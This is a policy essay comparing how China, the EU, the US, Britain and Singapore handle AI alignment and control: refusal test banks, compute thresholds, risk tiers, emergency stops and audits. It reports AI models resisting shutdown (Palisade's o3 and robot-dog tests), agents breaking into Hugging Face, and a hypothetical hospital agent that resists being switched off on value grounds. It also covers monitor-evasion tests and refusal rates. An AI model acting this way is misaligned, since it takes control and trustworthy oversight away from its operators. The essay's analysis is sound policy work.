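The standard builds on a technical document that TC260 published in early 2024. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* describes the document's list of 31 risks in five categories. The first is content that violates core socialist values, including content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the national image, or promotes terrorism or obscenity. The second is discrimination. The other three cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers that are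 too inaccurate or unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine.

The draft of that document also told companies to blacklist any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or inappropriate. This affects what a model learns as well as what it outputs. A company can quickly remove an output filter, but it can less easily add information that was missing from the training data.

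The 2024 document set three tests for a service's answers. The table shows each test's minimum size and pass mark, with invented results for one chatbot.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark | Example chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 930 acceptable (93%) |
| Questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%) |
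| Questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 12 refused (4%) |

These figures come from the 2024 document. In the Chinese text of GB/T 45654-2025, the assessment methods are in an annex for reference, so they are advisory even for companies that adopt the standard.

The third test prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every question. The test's questions cover China's political system, history and national heroes, along with personal matters such as age and health. A chatbot therefore has to answer some political questions, and the first test checks whether its answers are acceptable.

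The example chatbot passes all three tests, but its 12 failures in the second test could all involve the same risk. The questions that a chatbot should refuse cover 17 risks, with at least 20 questions on each. If the company samples 300 of the 500 questions at random, about 12 of them will come from a risk with 20 questions. The chatbot could have answered every sampled question about promoting terrorism, refused all the others, and still scored 96%.

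A separate pass mark for each risk would expose this weakness but require more questions. With only 12, one wrong answer lowers the score to 92%, so the company couldn't tell a chatbot that usually refuses from one that almost always does.

### What the score says about a model's goals

A good score shows that a service responds acceptably to questions like those in the bank, but not why. The 2024 document also called for a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, and a filter that uses such a list can block a question before it reaches the model, even if the model might have answered it. If the company later publishes the model for anyone to download, the filter stays on the company's servers.

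The test also examines answers, but an agent's goals show mainly in a series of actions, especially when an instruction gets in its way. CAICT cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model evaded shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even though the researchers had explicitly told it to allow it. Questions about socialism and discrimination would be very unlikely to reveal that tendency. CAICT also warns of models that break the rules in substance while appearing to comply, which is a problem for every kind of test.

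A bad score on the refusal tests is more informative than a good one. If a chatbot explains how to organise a terrorist attack, its training and filters have failed, whatever its goals are. The tests therefore help prevent some kinds of misuse, but a pass is not evidence that people can control the model.

It is also unclear how strictly anyone applies the standard. CSET, which translated it into English, doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers and how quickly they replace their models. In September 2026, ten months after the standard took effect, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's data and technology support centre, said that regular professional testing of safety guardrails and for contaminated training data was still an urgent gap, according to the state media outlet 央广网.

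TC260's 2026 framework treats a model's refusal of a user's instructions as a dangerous fault, but a model fails TC260's 2024 tests if it doesn't refuse enof them. These positions are compatible only if some people's instructions take precedence over others'. A chatbot that declines a forbidden question is following the developer's and the state's rules over the user's request, while a model that refuses to shut down is prioritizing its task over anyone's instructions. A framework that requires alignment with "human" intentions should therefore specify whose instructions take precedence, but TC260's entries on alignment don't.

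### Misalignment as a tendency in the EU's Code

The preamble to the EU's AI Act refers to control problems "relating to alignment with human intent". The Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values as separate sources of systemic risk, and gives disregard for fundamental rights as an example of the second.

The Code classes both as propensities, or tendencies, rather than capabilities. Most advanced models can write a convincing lie if a novelist asks for one, but a regulator has more reason to worry about how often a model lies without being asked. The evaluations that the Code requires can examine both capabilities and propensities.

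To test for loss of control, a tester might give an agent a task it can't finish with its existing permissions, then count how often it asks for help and how often it takes extra access without asking. If the agent took access without asking in 20 of 1,000 runs, its measured rate would be 2%. Such a test bears much more directly on human control than anything in the Chinese question banks. But the Code sets no pass mark for it, so the developer has to decide whether 2% is acceptable and justify that decision.

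Another propensity on the list is "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. This gives developers a firmer standard than "human values". For example, an agent that negotiates contracts shouldn't commit fraud, even if its operator didn't forbid it. The standard is less helpful where laws conflict, as they often do for a model that people use in dozens of countries.

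The Code's list of propensities mostly concerns conduct, but it also includes discriminatory bias, which overlaps with the second category of the Chinese standard. The Code has no equivalent of the first category's protection for the political system and the national image, so a European developer can't fail an evaluation under it merely because its model criticises the government.

### Ideological neutrality in American purchasing

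In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour ideological dogmas. The order's example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

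Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. For example, a model may write a speech in favour of a tax cut if an official requests one.

The Office of Management and Budget issued the implementing guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts and obtain basic documents from the seller, such as a summary of the model's characteristics and its rules for acceptable use. Users must also have a way to report bad output. For some purchases, agencies may ask for more, including the results of tests for bias, though there is no official set of test questions or passing score.

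Under the order, a seller that breaks the terms and doesn't correct the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model. But the order lets sellers comply by disclosing their instructions to the model, their specifications or their evaluations. The order is therefore considerably milder than the Chinese standard, and it applies only to what the government buys. It may still affect other customers, since it might be cheaper for a developer to sell everyone the same model.

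The order is almost entirely about the second meaning of alignment, and it gives federal contractors duties concerning a model's political slant. A model could satisfy both principles and still resist shutdown. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day, addressed that problem only by recommending research into making AI systems easier to interpret and control.

Neutrality is harder to define than the order suggests. If an official asked a model whether diversity training reduces discrimination at work, an answer that described the evidence as mixed would probably satisfy the order. But two honest reviewers might disagree about whether a more favourable answer was accurate or dogmatic. The order also names DEI as a dogma but names no right-wing dogma, so sellers can infer which kind of mistake is more likely to lose them a contract.

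Defenders of neutrality requirements in government purchasing can reasonably argue that any buyer may specify what it wants. A government that pays for a tool to summarise public comments has good reason to insist that the tool treat conservative and progressive comments alike. This argument would be weaker for a rule that covered every chatbot in the country.

### Research agendas in Britain and Singapore

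Britain has no official list of values for AI models. Its AI Security Institute funds research on alignment in the first sense, which means making advanced systems reliably act as people intend. The institute also studies how to keep a system under control if alignment fails.

*Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists an official of Singapore's media and technology regulator on its steering committee, beside scientists from China, Canada and the United States. The contributors took part as individuals, so the document is better evidence of agreement among researchers than of Singapore's policy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Singapore Consensus divides safety research into risk assessment, development and control. This separates research on control from research on building systems that behave well to begin with.

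The first meaning makes this kind of cooperation much easier. A researcher in Beijing and one in Boston can both want an agent to stop when its operator tells it to, even if they disagree on what it should say about Taiwan.

### Alignment as a condition of control, and control as insurance

Supporters of alignment argue that control is impossible without it. Every oversight tool described so far works better if the AI system cooperates. A reviewer relies on the system's account of what it did, and a stop button works only if the system has not copied itself elsewhere. If a system were working against its overseers, they would have to outwit it every time, which would become harder as systems improved. On this view, a government that requires stop buttons but neglects alignment is preparing only for systems that do not resist being stopped.

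The opposing argument is that nobody can yet verify alignment. In one experiment, an agent trained to collect a coin learned instead to run to the coin's usual location, and it looked aligned until the researchers moved the coin. On this view, a developer should assume that its training may have failed and limit what the system can do, much as a bank limits what even a trusted employee can transfer alone.

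OpenAI's framework shows how a company might combine the two. To establish that a misaligned model won't escape oversight and cause severe harm, the company can rely on "one or more" of four claims: that the model can't act autonomously, that it has good values, that it follows instructions, or that people and AI monitors would catch it. This wording would allow a developer to rely solely on the claim that its model has good values, with no other safeguard if that claim is wrong.

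Some of the evidence that OpenAI would accept is also fairly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one example, that past deployments show "no significant evidence of unexpected value alignment failures". A good record is reassuring about models similar to earlier ones, but much less so about a model with new abilities, which might have opportunities its predecessors never had.

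The two arguments are compatible, since each identifies a weakness in relying on the other approach alone. But control has a practical advantage for legislators, because an inspector can cut off an agent's access and see whether it stops, but can't yet examine a model's internals and confirm that its values are good. Until the tests for alignment improve, it makes sense to write enforceable duties about control first and to support alignment mainly through research and evaluation.

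Alignment in the second sense can even conflict with human control. For example, an agent that manages hospital beds might learn to value patients' lives above everything else. If the hospital decides to switch it off and the agent calculates that patients will die as a result, its values give it a reason to resist. The agent might be right, but staff who can stop it only when it agrees don't control it. The principle of human control therefore requires it to stop anyway.

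### When a safety duty becomes content control

The most serious objection to official values is that they let a government present censorship as safety, and China's standards give this objection a good deal of support. CSET's translation of a draft national standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, notes that the standard's definition of safety and security includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", which makes it easier to group a chatbot's politics with its dangerous abilities.

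Defenders of official values can reasonably reply that every country forbids some content, and that a model has to have some values, if only those of the company that trained it. The World Economic Forum (2024) points out that even privacy, which many people consider a fundamental right, means different things in different regions, and that some countries give more weight to collective security. If a handful of companies in California would otherwise choose a model's values for everyone, a government may have a better claim to choose them for its own citizens.

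That reply justifies some public role in choosing values, but not a single score that combines terrorism with damage to the national image. A company can raise its score by suppressing political criticism and report that its product has become safer, although the product is no less likely to help a terrorist. Combining the two also harms China's case abroad, because foreign governments can dismiss its sincere work on loss of control as more censorship.

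In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five models from elsewhere, in Chinese and English. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate than those of the other models.

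Chinese-language training data is a possible cause, since censors have already removed much of the sensitive material from the Chinese internet. But the Chinese models also refused far more often than the others in English, which suggests that their developers' choices played a large part. The questions were deliberately sensitive, so DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate may reflect what one of China's tests requires, and it doesn't mean that the model would fail the other test, which checks for refusing too much. Several of the models in the study are now old.

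American studies have mostly measured political slant. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and Republicans and Democrats often agreed about this. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant. The study measured how answers looked to readers, and an accurate answer can look slanted if one side dislikes the facts.

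*Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests that took opposite political sides, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it. A model did well if it helped both sides equally. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the grader, so small differences between companies mean little, though a gap as large as Llama's is harder to dismiss.

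These studies help show whether a chatbot is fair or willing to discuss politics, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it would obey its operators. A government that wanted to separate these questions could require developers to report one result for conduct such as gaining unauthorised access and another for political content. Customers and foreign regulators could then rely on the first result without accepting the second.

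*Seeking Human Security Consensus* (2026) goes further and proposes a single international scale for the values of generative AI. It bases the scale on a collection of real incidents, a sensible way to avoid starting from any one country's ideology. The scale would probably work best for harms that almost everyone recognises, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide. It can't settle cases where one government would record a chatbot's answer as an incident and another would record its refusal to answer.

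In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment*, the Chinese scholars Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue argue that people may gradually adopt the values of AI systems, first through deception and then by handing over their authority. The later stages they describe are speculative, and their remedy, a balance between humans and AI as two subjects, fits badly with a principle that keeps humans in charge. But the basic mechanism is plausible. If hundreds of millions of people get answers from a few chatbots, whoever chooses the chatbots' values will influence what those people come to see as normal, including what they expect a chatbot to refuse.

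## Risk grades, thresholds and emergency stops

However well a developer aligns a model, someone still has to decide how closely to control it and when to stop it. China's framework grades AI applications by their setting, their intelligence and the scale of their use. The EU and California start from the amount of computation used to train a model, and the EU's Code of Practice also makes developers decide in advance which test results would be unacceptable. Stopping a system that crosses one of these thresholds requires more than a shutdown button, and a developer cannot stop every copy of a model that it has published for download.

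### China's five grades

According to SESEC, version 1.0 of China's framework introduced only the concept of grading AI systems. Version 2.0 set out three factors for grading risk: the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. It also named five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The top four have the same Chinese names as the grades that China's emergency law uses for disasters and accidents, so officials already associate each with a certain strength of response. In version 3.0, TC260 kept the three factors and called for countermeasures that match the grade.

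Suppose a city of 500,000 people uses an AI system to set the chlorine dose in its drinking water. The scenario is serious because a wrong dose could make many people ill. The relevant level of intelligence is fairly low if the system only suggests a dose to an engineer, but higher if it changes the dose itself. The scale is one city. A regulator might reasonably grade the system that only gives advice as a considerable risk and the one that acts alone as a major risk. If the same software ran the waterworks of 30 cities, one faulty update could affect all of them, and "extremely serious" would be a better grade.

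Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system in version 2.0 as relatively high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". Its drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it, so another regulator might choose differently.

TC260 published a more detailed method in July 2026, in a draft national standard that China Briefing summarises. Companies would first classify an application by its setting, capabilities and task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously. They would then grade it by how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. An appendix lists risks to computer systems, information, the physical world, people's thinking and society, and ethics. The overall level would be the strictest applicable grade.

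If the water system scored 4 out of 5 for physical risk, 3 for risk to computer systems and 1 in each of the other three areas, its average would be only 2. Under this last rule of the draft standard, its grade would be 4, because low ethical risk does not reduce the physical danger to people who drink the water.

China Briefing advises companies to learn the method early so that they can design products and human oversight around a target grade. The water company might, for example, have an engineer approve each dose change. A grading system should encourage such oversight, but it does little good if the engineer approves everything. South Korea's exemption for decisions that a person reviews has the same weakness.

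The method suits chlorine dosing better than loss of control. Engineers can estimate how often a dosing system fails, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often an advanced agent will try to escape its limits. Two of TC260's three factors, scenario and scale, also describe how people use a system. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were taking part in an internal test and had no customers, so they might have received a low grade on those two factors until the attack.

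It is also unclear what a company would have to do after receiving a high grade. The framework is guidance, and the new standard will probably be a recommended one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an Asia Society finding that no Chinese regulation has formally established a risk classification comparable to the EU's. Wen Yuheng sensibly advises in China Daily that the level of specific risks should determine the level of safety measures, but someone still has to specify those measures.

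### Counting operations and revenue

A grade based on an application can come too late, since a model may be dangerous before anyone has found a use for it. European and American legislators therefore also classify models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

In the EU, the main threshold is 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes a model above this threshold matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, at 10^26. South Korea also uses 10^26, but its ministry can add further criteria.

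For most language models, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

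6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train on about 42 trillion tokens.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept estimates that are accurate to within 30%. The true figure for this model could therefore be between about 2.5 and 4.7 × 10^25, which would not change its position under either law. If a developer's estimate was 9 × 10^24, however, the true figure could be as high as about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25.

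Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that notification may therefore be due before training is complete. The model in the example would reach the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, 28% of the way through its training, but its developer could calculate this before training began.

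| Rule | Threshold | Example model | Main consequence of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 operations, as an indication | Above | Documentation and transparency |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 operations | Above | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce severe risks |
| California, frontier model | 10^26 operations | Below | Transparency and incident reports |
| California, large frontier developer | 10^26 operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Below | Publish a safety framework as well |
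| South Korea | 10^26 operations, with further criteria | Below | Assess and reduce risks; monitor incidents |

California's revenue threshold applies to the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same figure. The threshold spares small companies some expensive paperwork, but a company's revenue may have little to do with how dangerous its model is. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors, an extremely capable model and no product yet would not have to publish a safety framework.

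### Why compute is a weak guide to control

Training compute is at best a rough measure of capability. The V3 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, competed with the leading American models of the time. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Users can also make a model more capable after training by giving it tools, more time to reason or other agents to work with.

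Compute is an even weaker indicator of whether a model will stay under control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) treats loss of control as emerging only when a model has a misaligned motive, is capable of doing harm and evades monitoring. More compute generally increases capability and may help a model evade monitoring, but it does not determine the model's motives. Two models could have used the same amount of compute and still differ in whether they obey an order to stop. The paper's evidence comes from simulations, which it acknowledges need to be more realistic, but its argument on this point hardly depends on them.

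Compute thresholds are still useful because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The figure is also hard to dispute. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers have to test their models, though it is a poor measure of whether a model is safe to leave running.

### The EU's risk tiers

The EU's Code of Practice relies on test results for that second decision. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires a developer to define risk tiers for loss of control and for each of the other three risks that it must always assess. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though the developer may also include the model's propensities or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must then explain which tiers are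 acceptable and why.

It must also leave a safety margin, because tests may miss some of a model's capabilities, the model may improve after the test, and safeguards may be easier to get round than the developer thought.

Suppose a developer tells its models to try a forbidden side task, such as copying a file to an outside server, while a monitor watches. It decides that succeeding unnoticed in 20% of attempts would be unacceptable. Because the test is imperfect, the developer sets a margin of five percentage points and will act at 15%. Its current model succeeds in 8% of attempts, but its next model succeeds in 16%, so the developer has to act.

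Under the Code, the developer can proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. Here it is not, so the developer must hold back or restrict the release, or withdraw the model if customers already have it. It must also add safeguards and then assess the risk again. It might improve the monitor and keep the model off the internet, and if the score then fell to 9%, it could proceed. These requirements also apply when a developer can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

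The Code leaves the most important number, the acceptable level of risk, to the developer. CSET observes that developers must set this level in advance, so they cannot easily relax it just before a release. One company might choose 20% in the test above and another 50%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found substantial variation between developers' safety frameworks, so such differences are a realistic worry. Developers can also revise their frameworks, although the Code requires them to record how and why.

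Developers have less freedom in choosing their methods. The *Safety and Security Chapter* often requires methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. In METR's (2025) template, developers compare the results with the tiers before deciding whether to proceed. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

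Some companies already use a similar system. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. In April 2026 the company added an earlier set, called tracked capability levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis, explains that these lead to a proportionate assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. This helps because good safeguards can take months to build. A company that starts building them only at the critical level must either delay its product or release it with whatever protection is ready.

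### Circuit breakers and the duty to shut down

Holding back a release is relatively easy because the system isn't running yet. For systems already in use, version 2.0 of China's framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

A circuit breaker halts a system automatically when set conditions are met. American stock exchanges have one that usually pauses all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. An AI company might similarly cut off any agent that tries to reach an unapproved server. "One-click control" suggests that a person makes the decision. An automatic stop is faster and works when no one is on duty, but it will sometimes halt a harmless system. A person can recognise a false alarm but may need several minutes, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. A company that runs agents with access to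 money or infrastructure probably needs both automatic and manual stops.

In Europe, Article 14 of the AI Act requires a way to halt high-risk systems, but not general-purpose models as such.

California nearly adopted a broader duty. Senate Bill 1047 would have barred developers from starting to train a model that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million unless they could carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant halting the training, the model and all modified versions under the developer's control. Developers would have had to describe when they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off customers who trained such models.

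Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which became law a year later, requires Californian developers to report certain incidents in which they have lost control of a model, but it does not require them to have a way to shut the model down.

### What has to work for a stop to succeed

A shutdown can fail even when the software does not resist it. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update at the American trading firm Knight Capital made its computers send millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm needed about 45 minutes to stop them and lost more than $460 million.

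Knight's first problem was detecting the error. Its systems sent staff 97 emails referring to the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Detection is harder with an AI agent, which may produce false records. A stop button was no use to OpenAI while it didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

Someone needs the authority to stop the system without waiting for a meeting, but formal permission may not be enough. If a shutdown costs the company $1 million an hour and the alarm might be false, an engineer on the night shift has good reason to wait for more evidence. Companies can make this decision easier by writing down the conditions for a stop beforehand and promising not to punish anyone for an honest mistake. The EU's risk tiers similarly set conditions in advance for releasing a system.

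The person also needs access to a control that works. At Knight, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was running correctly, which spread the fault to those servers. An AI system may also be able to change the control itself. For example, an agent with permission to edit a computer's files may be able to edit the program that is supposed to shut it down.

*The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* (Tao, 2025) proposes physical power switches for stopping AI in an emergency. AI runs on chips that need electricity, so if people keep the switches separate from any digital system, no AI can turn the power back on. This is sound for one data centre, but less helpful if an agent has copied itself to rented servers in several countries. Cutting the power to a data centre would also stop every other customer's work. In most emergencies, operators would do better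 to cancel the agent's passwords and block its network access first, and keep the power switch in reserve.

The last requirement is a safe fallback. In the water example, the dose should stay within fixed limits when the AI system stops, and engineers should take over. Version 1.0 of China's framework (in English, AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*) advises users in key sectors to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. To be able to switch, they have to keep practising those methods. Passive loss of control can make even a working stop button unsafe to use. If the water company has dismissed the engineers who knew how to set the dose, pressing stop could be more dangerous than letting a slightly faulty system run.

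An emergency stop works only if all four parts work. If each worked 95% of the time, and their failures were independent, the stop would fail almost one time in five.

### Tests of whether models accept shutdown

These difficulties increase if the model interferes with its own shutdown. Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published the best-known test of this in 2025. It gave models a series of simple maths problems, warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down, and counted how often they disabled or altered the shutdown program so that they could continue.

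OpenAI's o3 interfered with shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when explicitly instructed to allow it, the figure CAICT cites, and in 79 of 100 when the instructions did not mention accepting shutdown. A smaller OpenAI model, codex-mini, interfered in 12 runs with the explicit instruction. The models from Anthropic, Google and xAI in that first set of tests complied every time they were told to allow shutdown. Even full compliance over 100 runs is limited evidence, because a model that refuses 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of complying in all of them.

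Palisade later tested more models with different instructions, and in the worst case a model interfered with shutdown in 97% of runs. In February 2026 it reported a test in which a language model controlled a robot dog. When a person pressed a shutdown button during a patrol, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 runs with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

Critics objected that the test gave the models conflicting orders, and that the results therefore showed confusion about instructions rather than anything like a wish to survive. The researchers had asked the models to complete a task but had also announced a shutdown that would prevent it, so a model that carried on may have misjudged which order mattered more. When other researchers made it clear that the shutdown took priority, some of the models stopped interfering with it.

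Palisade replied that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour in its own tests but did not remove it in every model. It also argued that a model should accept being stopped even when its instructions are imperfect, because instructions in ordinary use are often imperfect.

The critics are probably right that these tests are poor evidence of a survival instinct. But the model's motive matters less to the design of a stop than they suggest. Waterworks operators who need to halt a dosing system cannot first check whether somebody worded the model's instructions well. A stop should therefore work without the model's cooperation and be placed where the model has no permission to change anything.

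### Models that nobody can recall

Even a well-placed emergency stop works only on computers that its owner controls. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's knowledge. In July 2024, Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, close to the worked example above. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

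If such a model later turns out to resist shutdown, the developer can ask download sites to remove it, but usually doesn't know who already has a copy. Meta faced a milder version of this problem in 2023, when someone leaked the weights of its first Llama model. The company sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate.

Tao compares AI with humans and defines the end of an AI's life as the erasure of all its copies. Nobody can end a popular open model in this sense, so the EU Code's instruction to withdraw or recall a model is much weaker for such models. The full shutdown in SB 1047 would not have covered copies outside the developer's control. A duty to shut down those copies too would have been impossible to fulfil and would in effect have banned open releases.

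TC260 warns that users may remove an open model's safeguards, and this is also hard to regulate. Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of this, so whoever does it will rarely have to assess the modified model unless another rule applies.

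Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 of TC260's framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. They find its countermeasures "unsatisfying" because it proposes little more than better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

Open release also has advantages for human control. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can switch it off without asking a foreign company, and independent researchers can examine the weights for faults. But nobody controls every copy. That may be acceptable for a model that could do only limited damage in careless hands, but not for one that could spread from a single badly run server.

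Developers can reduce the risk of publishing a model's weights by first offering the model through their own servers for some months, so that serious faults appear while a recall is still possible. They also need a larger safety margin for an open model than for a closed one, because they cannot tighten the limits after release if they have underestimated the danger, and the margin has to cover every improvement that anyone may later make to the model.

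## Testing and auditing whether a system stays under control

Developers usually decide how much risk is acceptable, and they also run most of the tests that show whether a model exceeds it. Outsiders can also evaluate the model or audit whether the developer followed its own rules, and some governments run their own tests. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and six large American companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. But nobody has agreed on what these auditors should check or what counts as a pass, and models are becoming harder to test and monitor.

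### Evaluations, audits and government tests

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit checks whether the developer did what a law, a standard or its own safety framework requires. Suppose a company promises to test each new agent 500 times for attempts to gain extra access, and to hold back any agent that makes more than five. If it runs the 500 tests, finds 30 attempts and delays the release, the agent has failed its evaluation but the company would pass an audit. If it runs only 50 tests, finds none and releases the agent, the company would fail the audit even though the agent did well.

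Evaluators need access to the model itself. The developer's own staff can test any version at any time, while outside evaluators depend on what the developer gives them, which may be an ordinary customer account or an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. Evaluators produce scores and descriptions of failures, and the developer usually decides how to respond.

Auditors mostly need test results, activity logs, the documents behind a decision to release a model, and interviews with the staff who made that decision. They then give an opinion on whether the company did what it was supposed to do. A board, regulator or customer can act on that opinion only if they are able to read it.

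Public bodies that run tests can compare models from rival companies that would not show them to each other, and can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Their powers vary. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on developers' cooperation, whereas the European Commission can demand access to a model.

| Check | Who does it | What they may see | What they produce | Who acts on it |
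|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The developer or outside evaluators | The model, sometimes with its reasoning and without safeguards | Scores and descriptions of failures | Mainly the developer |
| Audit | An independent auditor | Records, logs, settings and staff | An opinion on the developer's conduct | The board, regulators or customers |
| Government test | A public institute or regulator | What the law or an agreement allows | Private reports and some public findings | The developer, and the government if it has legal powers |

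### What each jurisdiction requires

The EU has the most detailed rules on evaluation. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by having testers try to make them misbehave. The Code of Practice adds standards for these evaluations. In the template that METR based on the Code, a developer runs quick tests at set points, such as each time effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, or before a model gets new tools. The developer also does a full assessment before release and usually repeats it at least every six months for its most capable model on the market. The quick tests matter for loss of control because an agent can cause trouble inside a company long before release.

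Under the template, outside evaluators also get access to the most capable version of a model, its written reasoning, and a version with minimal safeguards. But the developer does not need outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. The Code also exempts a developer that looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so this could happen fairly often.

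For most high-risk systems, such as hiring software, the AI Act lets developers certify their own compliance, including with Article 14's rules on human oversight. Outside bodies mainly assess biometric systems and products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. So when these duties take effect, a bank may buy a lending system whose stop button only its developer has examined.

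According to 央广网, China's framework combines company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, and its tests change with the technology and continue throughout a system's life. This division of work is sensible in principle, since companies can test everything cheaply and regulators can check whether they did so honestly. But the framework is guidance, so it does not require companies to hire a third party.

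Chinese companies have made separate safety commitments. The state research institute CAICT drafted the first set, which an industry alliance released in December 2024. CAICT reports that 22 companies have signed and that 18 disclosed their practices in July 2025. That month, CAICT also led the release of a broader set of seven commitments at a conference in Shanghai. The text CAICT published in Chinese and English commits companies to red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) before they release or update a model. Companies also promise to appoint someone responsible for safety, protect data and infrastructure, disclose their models' limitations, study frontier risks and cooperate internationally.

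None of the seven commitments mentions loss of control. The commitment on frontier risks concerns misuse, and the one on testing lists abilities such as reasoning and decision-making and fields such as medicine and law. The red team may consist of the company's own employees. A company could therefore keep all seven commitments without testing whether its agents accept shutdown.

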